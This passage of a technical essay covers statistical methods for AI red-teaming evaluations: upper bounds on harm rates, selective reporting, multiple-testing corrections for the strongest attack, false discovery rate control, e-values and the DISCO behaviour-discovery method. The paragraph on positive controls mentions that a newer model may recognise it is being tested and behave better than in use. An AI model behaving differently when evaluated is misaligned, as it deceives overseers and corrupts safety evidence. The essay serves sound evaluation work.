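Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure, and correctly concludes that the clean result is the stronger evidence if the harm rate in question is above about 0.13%. But Kaur notes that one failure counts against the system only when that rate is below about 0.27%. At a rate of 1%, for example, a team would expect about five failures in 520 tests, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. A failure therefore counts against the system but is outweighed by a clean result only in the narrow range between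 about 0.13% and 0.27%.

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble the requests that matter. If many prompts are variations on one idea, 520 prompts provide less evidence than 520 independent tests. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. But a clean result on one kind of request puts no limit on the harm rate for another kind unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

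The calculations also fail if a team shows only the attacks that didn't work. Suppose it runs 20 strategies on 100 requests each, and every strategy has a true success rate of 1%. On average, about seven strategies will break nothing. A report that shows just those seven can truthfully state that 700 tests produced no breaks. A reader would then calculate an upper limit of 0.43%, less than half the true rate. The full results would show about 20 breaks in 2,000 tests.

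Readers can rarely tell whether a report leaves out bad results. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better "on every prompt injection evaluation we report". There is no sign that the company left out bad results, but the sentence would also be true if it had. Kaur recommends that developers publish their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance, which would let readers compare the planned tests with the reported ones.

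In the same card, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The weight of this statement depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. OpenAI added a similar caveat about some of the clean results in its Astra card six days after publishing it, warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

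### Attacks that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

Kaur extends the argument from fixed sets of requests to any way of attacking a system. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed attack multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). By the same reasoning, a successful attack multiplies them by q₁/q₀. An attack that breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe systems therefore leaves the odds unchanged whether it succeeds or fails.

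Suppose attack A breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, while attack B breaks 40% of unsafe systems and 2% of safe ones. A report that ranks attacks by success rate would put A first, but a success with A raises the odds that a system is unsafe by only 6%, while a success with B multiplies them by 20. A failure with B is also slightly more informative, dividing the odds by 1.6 compared with 1.5 for A.

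Choosing attacks for their high success rates can produce a test that is bad at telling systems apart. Gray Swan risks this by preferring attacks that work on many models, because an attack that breaks every current model cannot be used to rank them. The benchmark still separates newer systems, such as OpenAI's two models, at 8.5% and 27.0%.

A small test with a strong attack can provide as much evidence as a very large test with a weak one. If an attack campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of requests with a 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 tests without a harmful response to cut the odds as much. But the campaign counts as one test, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the earlier responses.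 To get a second test, the team has to start again with a different attacker or random seed and no information from the first campaign.

To estimate q₁, a team has to measure how often the attack breaks a system already known to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur found that developers often build such systems but almost never report the result. Without that result, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the system was safe or because the attack would have failed against any system. The estimate of q₁ can also be too optimistic, since a newer model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

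## Family-wise corrections and intervals for the strongest attack

Red teams also make claims about their strongest attack, for example that it succeeds on more than 40% of requests. In case B, where 20 strategies of varying strength are each tested on a separate set of 100 requests, the highest-scoring strategy typically succeeds on 51. Whether that result supports the claim depends on how many strategies were tested.

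A strategy with a true rate of 40% would break 51 or more of 100 requests with probability 0.0168. This is the p-value from an exact binomial test. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 supports a claim, so a team that had tested only this strategy could say its true rate is above 40%.

But suppose all 20 strategies have a true rate of exactly 40%. The best of them will break 51 or more requests in 29% of tests, so the result is not surprising. If the team applies the 0.05 standard to each strategy separately, it has a 58% chance of wrongly declaring at least one to be above 40%. This 58% is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false claim among all the claims tested.

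### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of claims, so each of the 20 strategies needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The winning strategy's p-value of 0.0168 is too high. The strategy would have needed 55 breaks to support "above 40%", and with 51 the team can only claim "above 36%". The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and 20 chances of 0.0025 add up to 0.05. This holds even if the strategies' results are correlated.

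The Bonferroni correction also widens confidence intervals, because it divides the 5% error rate by the 20 strategies. The usual 95% interval for 51 breaks in 100 runs goes from about 41% to 61%. The corrected interval extends 3.02 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, so it goes from about 36% to 66%. In at least 95% of tests, all 20 corrected intervals contain their strategies' true rates, so the interval for the strongest strategy contains its true rate at least that often, whichever strategy comes out strongest.

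This protection requires either more requests or accepting more missed findings. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample size by about 2.11, and the same calculation gives about 1.9 for 20 strategies. In case B, about 95% of strategies that score 51 have a true rate above 40%, so the correction blocks a claim that would usually be right. It has to protect against the possibility that all 20 true rates are 40%, and it doesn't use the evidence in the other 19 scores that the true rates vary widely.

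Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never allows fewer claims. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The smallest p-value still has to reach 0.0025, so the headline attack is no more likely to pass than under Bonferroni's method. Holm's method also helps the other strategies little. A strategy with 54 breaks has a p-value of 0.0032, which passes only if at least five strategies have already passed.

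*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found a small gain in simulations of AI evaluations. For yes-or-no outcomes, Holm's method raised the chance of detecting a real effect from 21.0% to 21.9%, and both methods had a family-wise error rate of 2.3%. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of language models, also found that the two methods flagged almost the same results.

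### Using the overlap between strategies

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when many strategies break the same requests. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, describe an extreme case in which tests fall into blocks and every test in a block gives the same result. A team then needs to correct only for the number of blocks. If 20 strategies were four ideas, each in five interchangeable wordings, the p-value would have to be below 0.0127, and 52 breaks would be enough instead of 55.

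Real strategies don't fall into such neat blocks, so the team has to estimate the overlap from its data. The max-T method does this by simulating how far above its true rate the luckiest strategy is likely to score. It starts from a table with one row per request and one column per strategy:

1. Draw 100 rows at random with replacement, keeping each row whole.
2. For each strategy, subtract its original rate from its rate in the redrawn table, and divide by its standard error.
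3. Record the highest of the 20 results.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the value c that only 5% of the recorded results exceed.
5. Set each strategy's lower limit at its measured rate minus c standard errors.

Resampling whole rows preserves the correlation between strategies, because an easy request then enters or leaves the sample for all of them at once. If the team resampled each strategy's column separately, the strategies would look independent and the method would gain almost nothing over Bonferroni. Repeated attempts on the same request and requests that are variations on one idea also have to stay together. The method is unreliable for strategies that broke almost no requests, since their standard errors are poorly estimated. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) uses a related procedure with 10,000 resamples to set a lower limit on the accuracy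 of the best of several prediction models.

For 20 independent strategies, c is 2.80, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.81 for a one-sided limit. If every pair of strategies has a correlation of 0.43, as in the earlier example of shared requests, c falls only to 2.69, equivalent to a Bonferroni correction for 14 strategies. At a correlation of 0.9, c falls to about 2.17, equivalent to correcting for between three and four. For a winning strategy with 51 breaks, the lower limit would be 37.0% under Bonferroni, 37.6% at a correlation of 0.43, and 40.1% at 0.9.

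These equivalents are higher than the effective numbers of strategies for selection bias, which were about 8 and 2 at the same correlations. Luck shared by all strategies doesn't add to the selection bias, but it can still lift the winner above 40%, so a correction for false claims has to allow for it.

Permutation is an alternative to resampling when the claim is a comparison. Suppose a team runs 20 strategies on the same requests against an old and a new version of a system, and wants to know which work less well on the new one. If the versions are equally vulnerable, their results are interchangeable. For each request, the team flips a coin and, if it lands heads, swaps the two versions' results for all 20 strategies together. It then records the largest of the 20 differences in success rate, and repeats all of this many times. A strategy's actual drop supports a claim if it exceeds 95%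 of the recorded maxima. A claim about a fixed level, such as a 40% success rate, involves no second version to swap with, so it requires resampling.

Meinshausen and colleagues proved that the permutation method's cutoff is close to the best possible single cutoff when there are very many tests, few real effects, and correlation only within fairly small blocks. A red team with 20 strategies is far from that situation, but the method's validity doesn't depend on having many tests.

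### The 51% stays where it was

Bonferroni, Holm and max-T make false claims less likely, but they don't correct the headline figure. The winner in case B is still reported at 51%, although strategies with that score have an average true rate of 47.5%. Reporting "51% (36% to 66%)" instead of "51% (41% to 61%)" shows the uncertainty more honestly, but the estimate is just as inflated.

Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, argue that this also makes the intervals wider than necessary, because an interval centred on a biased figure must be wide enough to make up for the bias. In their simulations with 100 equally good options, even the narrowest symmetric interval anyone could have used, which required knowing the true values, was wider on average than an interval that corrected for the selection directly.

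Much of the unnecessary width is at the upper end, because the strongest attack's measured success rate tends to be higher than its true rate. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites earlier work showing that only the lower end needs correction when the results are independent. The interval in the running example would then be 36% to 61%. For a defence chosen because its measured rate was the lowest, the upper end needs the correction instead.

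### Which strategies belong to the family

The family should include every strategy that the report could have highlighted as the strongest. If a team tried 60 strategies and dropped 40 after a few disappointing requests, it should correct for 60, because any of the 40 would have stayed in the test if it had started well. If the report also highlights the harm category in which the attack did best, the family should include every combination of strategy and category.

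The family also depends on what the team wants to claim. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* fixes its families before looking at any p-values and distinguishes two kinds of claim about a ranking. For 20 strategies, comparing each one with the next in the ranking takes 19 tests, while comparing every pair takes 190.

Overestimating the number of strategies tried widens the strongest attack's interval only a little. Correcting for 60 strategies instead of 20 widens it from 36–66% to 34–68%, and correcting for 1,000 widens it to 31–71%. A team with poor records can therefore use a number that is certainly high enough.

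If a report leaves out abandoned strategies, readers can divide 0.05 by the p-value for the strongest attack to find how many strategies the team could have tried before a claim fails a Bonferroni correction. For "above 40%", 0.05/0.0168 is just under 3, so the claim survives only if the team tried at most two strategies. The p-value for "above 30%" is about 0.000009, so that claim would survive even if the team had tried 5,000, and readers can safely accept it without knowing how many attempts the team left out.

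Counting the strategies a team ran is not enough if it invents new ones after seeing results on the same requests. Suppose that after each test the team develops its attack in one of two directions, depending on the result. It runs only 20 strategies, but different results would have led it to others, and it could have reached more than a million in all. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would extend the interval by about 27 points on each side.

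The team can avoid this by testing each new strategy on fresh requests, so that the strategy's design can't depend on the requests used to test it. If the team doesn't know in advance how many strategies it will invent, it can test the k-th one at a level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These levels never add up to more than 0.05, however many strategies the team tests. But later strategies need much smaller p-values, about 0.00012 or less for the twentieth.

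### Conditioning on who won

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, correct the estimate as well as the interval. Their conditional method starts from the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up's rate was s, the winner's rate cannot have been lower than s, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below s cut off. For a winner with true rate p, independent results and a standard error SE, the probability of scoring at least 51% is then

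[1 − Φ((51% − p)/SE)] / [1 − Φ((s − p)/SE)]

The lower limit is the p for which this equals 0.025, and the upper limit is the p for which it equals 0.975. The corrected estimate, the p for which it equals 0.5, is as likely to be too high as too low.

The table applies the method to a winner with 51 breaks in 100, using a standard error of 5 points. The second column gives the p-value needed to claim that the winner's true rate is above 40%, and the last column gives the hybrid interval explained below.

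| Runner-up's rate | p-value needed for "above 40%" | Conditional estimate | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36% | 0.041 | 51.0% | 41–61% | 41–61% |
| 46% | 0.0066 | 49.4% | 31–61% | 34–61% |
| 50% | 0.0014 | 34.5% | 0–58% | 33–59% |

When the winner is 15 points ahead, the conditional interval is the same as the usual one, and the p-value of 0.0168 is enough to support the claim. When the winner is only one point ahead, the interval has no useful lower limit. Even a weak strategy would typically score just above the runner-up in the rare tests it wins, so a very low true rate is consistent with the data.

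The p-values in the second column come from the rule in *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) that the smallest p-value must be less than 0.05 times the next smallest. This conditional test is easier to pass than Bonferroni only when the other strategies are clearly below the claimed level. If the other 19 strategies all have a true rate of exactly 40% and the winner is clearly stronger, the smallest of those 19 p-values averages about 0.05. The winner then typically needs a p-value of about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, the same as under Bonferroni.

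Near ties are common in red teaming. When 20 equally good strategies are each tested on 100 requests, the two highest scores are on average only about 2 points apart. In case B, the average gap is about 5 points. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that conditional intervals have infinite expected length.

The corrected estimate is also erratic near a tie. Moving the runner-up from 46% to 50% lowers the winner's estimate by 15 points, although the winner's result hasn't changed. In case B, strategies that score 51% have an average true rate of 47.5% whatever the runner-up scores, so 34.5% is a large overcorrection. The method doesn't use the spread of the other scores, which would show that a true rate near 47% is more plausible.

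Corrections can be large in real data too. When Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on charitable giving, their estimates for the best-performing treatment were below the entire conventional confidence interval.

Their hybrid method first uses a small part of the permitted 5% error to compute a very cautious interval that, much like Bonferroni's, allows for all the strategies. It then applies the conditional method, also assuming that the true rate lies inside the cautious interval. If the first step uses a tenth of the permitted error, the cautious interval in the example runs from about 33% to 69%, so the hybrid interval can't extend below about 33% even in a tie. With a runner-up at 50%, the hybrid estimate is still only about 36%, so the method improves the interval much more than the estimate.

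The hybrid interval also has a weaker guarantee. With the conditional method, among the tests that a particular strategy won, 95% of the intervals contain that strategy's true rate. With the hybrid method, the 95% applies only to all tests together, whichever strategy wins. When a weak strategy wins by a fluke, the hybrid interval may miss the true rate almost every time, but such wins are too rare to lower the overall figure much. A developer who will act on one named attack has reason to want the conditional guarantee, while an organisation that publishes many headline rates may be satisfied with the overall one.

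### Correcting only for plausible winners

Locally simultaneous inference corrects for fewer strategies by leaving out those that had no realistic chance of winning. It uses a small part of the permitted error rate to identify the plausible winners and the rest for a Bonferroni-type correction over those alone. Its coverage guarantee holds on average across repetitions of the experiment, not separately for each strategy that might win. In its refined form, its intervals are never wider than those from correcting for every strategy. If two strategies nearly tie for the win, both stay in the correction.

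Zrnic and Fithian illustrate the method with two independent candidates and 90% intervals. While either could plausibly be the best, the interval extends 1.95 standard errors to each side. If the method rules out the weaker candidate, the interval extends 1.67, close to the uncorrected 1.645. But the method does this only when the measured gap between the two is more than 7.9 standard errors, or about 40 percentage points for a red team with 100 requests.

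Their later method, the "zoom correction" from *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, gives each strategy less weight in the correction the further it falls behind the winner. It doesn't reserve a share of the allowed error for the first step. If the winner is far enough ahead of the others, the interval becomes the ordinary uncorrected one. The basic version works with any correlation between strategies and doesn't require normally distributed errors.

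But it changes little for typical red-team samples. The lower end of the interval is the same as Bonferroni's unless some strategy trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni half-width. In the running example that is 60 points, and no strategy can trail by that much because the winner scored 51%. The interval stays at about 36% to 66%, and locally simultaneous inference doesn't improve it either. With 1,600 requests per strategy, the threshold would be about 15 points, and strategies below 36% would begin to drop out of the correction.

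The zoom correction's interval also covers the highest true rate among all the strategies tested, and the correction can list the strategies that might be the best. On a 2024 leaderboard of language models, Zrnic and Fithian used it to narrow the candidates for the highest win rate to six models, compared with nine under Bonferroni. In the running example, any strategy that scored above about 21% could still be the best.

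### Choosing the winner partly at random

Conditional intervals become so wide near a tie because the choice of winner is all or nothing: one more break for the runner-up could have changed the headline. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, published in July, soften the choice by making it partly random. The team picks strategy j with probability

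exp(p̂ⱼ/T) / Σᵢ exp(p̂ᵢ/T), with T = qσ / ln m

where p̂ⱼ is the strategy's measured rate, σ is the standard deviation of all m measured rates, and q is a number the team sets in advance. On average, the chosen strategy's measured rate is at most qσ below the highest one. A small q makes the choice almost the same as picking the top scorer.

The team can correct for the selection because it knows exactly how likely each strategy was to be chosen. The method conditions on which strategy was chosen, so it gives the stronger guarantee for a named attack. Near a tie, the runner-up is nearly as likely to be chosen as the winner, and a small change in either score changes these probabilities only slightly. Without a sharp cutoff, the interval stays a reasonable length.

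In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, Bakshi and colleagues chose the top three options and set q to 1. The ordinary conditional intervals were 70% longer than theirs when the options were close together and 18.5% longer when they were further apart. Their intervals were at most as long as those from the zoom correction, despite the stronger guarantee. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) develops a related approach that introduces randomness through the p-values.

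A red team may still find the method hard to accept. With q set to 1 and a typical set of scores from case B, the team would choose the top-scoring strategy only about 70% of the time, and on average the chosen strategy's measured rate would be about 2 points below the highest. The team could publish all 20 rates and use the random choice only to decide which one gets the interval. But it has to make the random choice only once and keep the result, because redrawing until a more impressive attack comes up would bring the selection bias back. The method also can't correct a report that has already named its top scorer, since that choice was not random.

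## Controlling the share of false findings

Many red-team reports list weaknesses instead of leading with one attack. A developer who receives a list of 30 needs most of the entries to be real, but a single false entry only wastes the time someone spends investigating it. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods limit the chance of making even one false claim. This is stricter than the developer needs, and it keeps some real weaknesses off the list.

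Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of false claims instead. If a team reports R claims and V of them are false, the false discovery rate (FDR) is

FDR = E[V/R], counting V/R as 0 when R = 0

Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of a company that screens many chemicals for possible drugs. It wants as many candidates as possible, but too many false leads would burden the follow-up work. A red team that hands its list of attacks to engineers is in much the same position. Benjamini and Hochberg consider the stricter standard right when someone will choose a single treatment from those that passed, because one false claim can then make the whole conclusion wrong. The same applies to a report that headlines its strongest attack.

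### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Suppose a team tests the claim "this strategy succeeds on more than 10% of requests" for each of 20 strategies. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, and the team wants an FDR of at most 10%. It sorts the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with a limit of i × 0.10/20. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit, and reports that claim and every claim with a smaller p-value.

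| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

The team reports three findings, compared with one under Bonferroni at the same 10% level. The remaining p-values are all at least 0.20, so none can pass, because the limit never exceeds 0.10. If the second p-value had been 0.011, just over its own limit, the team would still have reported it, because the third is within its limit.

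If all 20 claims were false, about 20 × 0.012 = 0.24 of them would have p-values of 0.012 or less on average. Three claims did, so at most about 8% of the list should be false. Adding the fourth claim would mean accepting p-values up to 0.03, which raises the estimate to 0.6 false claims out of four, or 15%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure gives the longest list for which this estimate stays within the target. They also prove that, for independent tests, the FDR is at most the target times the share of tested claims that are false. If half of the 20 claims are false, the FDR is at most 5%.

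The 10% is an average over many tests, and a particular list can have a much higher share of false findings. If none of the 20 claims is true, every finding the team reports is false, and the procedure only limits how often the team reports any, to at most 10% of tests. A low FDR also isn't evidence that the list is complete, since a team that never reports a weakness has an FDR of zero.

Whether a claim passes also depends on the other claims tested with it. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons, in which lower mortality had a p-value of 0.0095. The mortality result passes at an FDR of 5% only because three other comparisons, on allergic reactions and bleeding, had smaller p-values. If those three p-values had been large, the limit for mortality would have been 0.0033.

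A red team could exploit this, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose it adds ten weaknesses it already knows about, with p-values near zero, to the 20 claims above. The claim with a p-value of 0.03 now ranks 14th of 30, its limit rises to 0.047, and it passes. The list of 14 still meets the 10% target, but any false claims must be among the four from the original 20. If all 20 original claims were false, about 0.9 of them would fall below 0.047 on average, which is nearly a quarter of the four. The team should therefore leave known weaknesses out of the calculation.

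### When the results are related

Strategies that face the same requests tend to do well or badly together. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the procedure still works under a condition called positive regression dependence. It requires that a higher score for a strategy whose claim is false never makes high scores for the others less likely. Normally distributed scores meet this condition if no such strategy's score is negatively correlated with any other. Scores from a shared set of requests usually meet it.

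Claims that compare strategies with each other can break the condition. A lucky result for strategy B supports "B beats C" but counts against "A beats B". For cases like this, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide the target by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of claims. For 20 claims the sum is about 3.6, so a target of 10% becomes 2.8%. The first three limits fall to 0.0014, 0.0028 and 0.0042, and only the p-value of 0.001 passes.

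*Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) points out that without this division, the FDR can exceed its target by roughly a factor of the logarithm of the number of claims. But the worst case requires a form of dependence that Benjamini and Yekutieli call "quite bizarre".

Even when the procedure keeps the FDR within its target, correlation makes false findings occur in groups. Suppose the 20 strategies are wordings of one idea that always produce the same p-value, and none of the claims is true. In one test out of ten, the shared p-value is 0.10 or less and the team reports 20 false findings. In the other nine, it reports none. The FDR is exactly 10%, even though every finding the team reports is false.

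### Intervals for the findings on the list

The false coverage rate applies the same idea to confidence intervals. It is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true rate, with the share again set to zero if the team reports none. For selected strategies, ordinary 90% intervals can miss the true rate far more than 10% of the time.

*Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (Morrison and Simon, 2017) describes a correction that Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed in 2005. A team that selects R of m strategies and wants a false coverage rate of at most q gives each interval a confidence level of 1 − Rq/m. For three strategies out of 20 and a q of 10%, the level is 98.5%, so each interval extends 2.43 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary 90% interval and 2.81 for a Bonferroni interval. The intervals get narrower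 as the team reports more strategies, and a team that reports all 20 can use ordinary 90% intervals.

Sometimes nobody can state the selection rule, for example because an analyst picked the entries that looked most alarming. The safe version then also divides by the sum, 3.6, which raises the confidence level to 99.6%. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) avoids this extra division under any selection rule, but its method requires intervals built from e-values, which the next part explains.

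As with Bonferroni's intervals, much of the added width is at the upper end, where it is least useful for a selected strategy. Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, keep roughly the corrected lower end and the ordinary upper end when the team selects strategies for high scores. For a measured rate of 51% with a standard error of 5 points, this changes the interval from about 39–63% to about 39–59%. The new midpoint is 49%, slightly below the measured rate.

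### E-values and searches that change course

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a test that runs every strategy on a preset number of requests and then calculates all the p-values. Automated red teams rarely work that way. They try a strategy, look at the results, drop it or test it on more requests, and add new ones as they go. An ordinary p-value is no longer valid if the team uses it to decide when to stop testing.

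An e-value is an alternative measure of evidence that allows this. It is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the claim is false, so a large e-value is evidence for the claim. It can be thought of as the amount someone ends up with after betting $1 on the claim, at odds that would be fair or worse for the bettor if the claim were false.

To test the claim that a strategy succeeds on more than 30% of requests, a team could multiply its stake by 5/3 for each success and by 5/7 for each failure. At a true rate of exactly 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 5/3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. If the strategy succeeds on 12 of the first 20 requests, the e-value is 31. The team can look at this result and decide to run ten more requests. If five succeed, the e-value rises to 74. No rule for when to stop can raise the average e-value above 1 for a false claim, because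 the team can't know the next result before it bets.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that e-values also make it easy to build on earlier work. An e-value of only 3 from a first experiment is still useful, because a later team can multiply it by the e-value from its own fresh data. A p-value of 0.1 is much harder to combine with later results.

E-values can give weaker evidence than an exact test. If a claim is false, the probability that its e-value is x or more is at most 1/x, so an e-value of 31 corresponds to a p-value of 0.032. An exact test of the same data, 12 successes in 20, gives a p-value of 0.005.

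Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. With K claims and a target of α, the team sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (kα)

It then reports the k claims with the largest e-values. With 20 claims and a target of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200, two findings need at least 100 each, and three need at least 67 each. A team with e-values of 150, 90 and 70 would report all three, although 150 would not be enough by itself.

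The rule works whatever the correlations between claims. If the team reports R claims, each false one adds 1/R to the false share of the list. A claim is on the list only if its e-value is at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value. A false claim's e-value averages at most 1, so each false claim adds at most α/K on average. There are at most K false claims, so the false share averages at most α. Correlations don't affect this bound because averages add up in the same way whether or not the e-values are related.

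But *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, so the method loses real findings. The loss is especially large when a team converts p-values into e-values. A common conversion turns a p-value p into κ × p^(κ−1), where the team chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. Even with the best possible κ, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of only 53. In the example with 20 p-values, the basic e-BH rule would therefore report nothing, compared with three findings under Benjamini-Hochberg. For a team with a fixed plan and positively correlated results, p-values are normally the better choice.

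The proof treats the number of claims, K, as fixed, but an adaptive search may test more hypotheses in one run than in another. Suppose an automated agent stops proposing hypotheses as soon as one gets a high e-value. If a false hypothesis gets a high e-value early by chance, the search ends with a small K, which lowers the required e-value. The team can avoid this by fixing an upper limit in advance and using it in place of K. If the limit is 30 and the search tests only ten hypotheses, every e-value has to be three times as high as it would with a limit of ten.

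### Failure cases and failure patterns

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures how often automated searches report behaviours that aren't there. It distinguishes a failure case, which is one input that makes a model go wrong, from a failure pattern, which is a regular link between a kind of input and a behaviour. For example, one badly mirrored snowflake drawing is a failure case for an image model, while mirroring fewer than 90% of snowflake drawings correctly is a failure pattern. Patterns are often more useful to developers, but a single example can't establish one, because a pattern is a claim about how often the behaviour occurs on inputs nobody has tried yet.

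The five tasks concerned ordinary behaviours, not harmful ones:

- **Word Count:** for which dishes does a model write longer recipes in French than in English?
- **Hedging:** on which topics does a model answer without hedging words?
- **Cats:** when does an image model favour cats of a certain colour?
- **Handedness:** when does an image model draw a disproportionate number of right-handed people?
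- **Symmetry:** which patterns can an image model mirror accurately?

A language model ran each search with a budget of 400 to 900 queries. The researchers compared five existing methods that use no statistical test. The simplest is self-report, in which the target model describes its own behaviour. The most elaborate is an investigator agent that logs every query and response and plans the next batch from the log.

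A fresh agent tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. A pattern counted as a true discovery if the new results gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. Madras and colleagues estimated the false discovery rate (FDR) mainly with the Storey estimator. If a pattern doesn't exist, its new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of all false patterns should have p-values above 0.5. Doubling the share of findings with p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share that are false.

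Madras and colleagues give an overall FDR range of roughly 0.4 to 0.95 for the uncorrected methods, though single results in their tables range from 0.08 to 1.00. Each method's average over the seven combinations of task and models falls between about 0.38, for the investigator agent, and 0.82, for self-report. In one Symmetry search, the investigator agent produced the claim that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 completes fewer than 90% of half-hidden Chinese characters correctly. In the replication, gpt-image-2 completed 95 out of 100 correctly.

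Some of the highest figures are overestimates. When claims are the opposite of the truth, their new p-values are close to 1 rather than evenly spread, so the estimator counts each of these claims twice. On Hedging, the estimated FDR of self-report is 1.00, although about one in nine of the reported patterns replicated. Counting every finding with a p-value above 0.05 as false gives an FDR of 0.81. The two measures mostly agree on average, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on the estimator.

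Madras and colleagues then added e-BH with a target FDR of 10%. Each method used half of its budget to find patterns and the other half to test them with new queries. The average FDR of each method fell to 0–2% on the text tasks and 7–19% on the image tasks. The highest FDR for a single method and task was still 29%, for self-report on Handedness. The researchers suspect that some hypotheses were not valid, testable claims.

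The number of true discoveries fell by an average of 36%. On the text tasks, the loss ranged from 17% for a method that adapts its queries to earlier responses to 75% for one that spreads them evenly over fixed categories. The stricter standard caused only part of this loss, because each method also had half as many queries for its search. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to follow up false leads. On the text tasks, the investigator agent reported an average of 7.5 patterns per run without correction, of which 4.0 replicated. With e-BH it reported 3.2, of which 3.0 replicated, so a developer would lose one real pattern per run and avoid more than three false ones.

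### How DISCO recovers lost discoveries

Madras and colleagues developed a method called DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) to correct for only the hypotheses that the search actually tests. In each round, an agent picks an earlier hypothesis or proposes a new one. The system sends a batch of new queries to the target, runs a statistical test, and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result. A hypothesis leaves the search when its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds. In these experiments, the system also abandoned any hypothesis whose e-value fell below 0.99. At the end, DISCO applies e-BH with the number of hypotheses tested.

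Using the actual number is safe only if the search can't react to the exact e-values. The agent that picks hypotheses therefore sees only whether each e-value is low, moderate or high, and never sees the target's responses. Once these categories are known, the number of hypotheses gives no further information about the exact e-value of a false one. The resulting guarantee is

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K̄ × P_H

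where E_A is the average e-value of a false hypothesis that has stayed below 50, taken at the round where this average is highest. P_H is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches 50 within three rounds, and K̄ is an upper limit on the number of hypotheses. The researchers calculate E_A and P_H by simulation, then adjust α so that the total stays within the target.

The experiments used a version of the guarantee that is calculated after each run and is usually less strict. It keeps the FDR at or below 10% as long as no false hypothesis has reached 50. On average, the chance that one has reached 50 is at most about 4% on the text tasks and 2% on the image tasks. Including those runs raises the guaranteed limit to about 14% for text and 12% for images. The measured FDR was at most 2% on every task.

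DISCO made an average of 7.1 true discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for a similar search that had to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. On average, DISCO also made more true discoveries than any of the uncorrected methods, although those methods' lists averaged only about eight entries at most. On Symmetry, it made only about one true discovery per run, compared with 2.25 for the uncorrected investigator agent.

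These averages combine the restricted version of DISCO with a version that shows the agent exact e-values and summaries of the responses. On the text tasks, the restricted version made 8.9 true discoveries and the other made 5.3, so hiding these details does not seem to have harmed the search.

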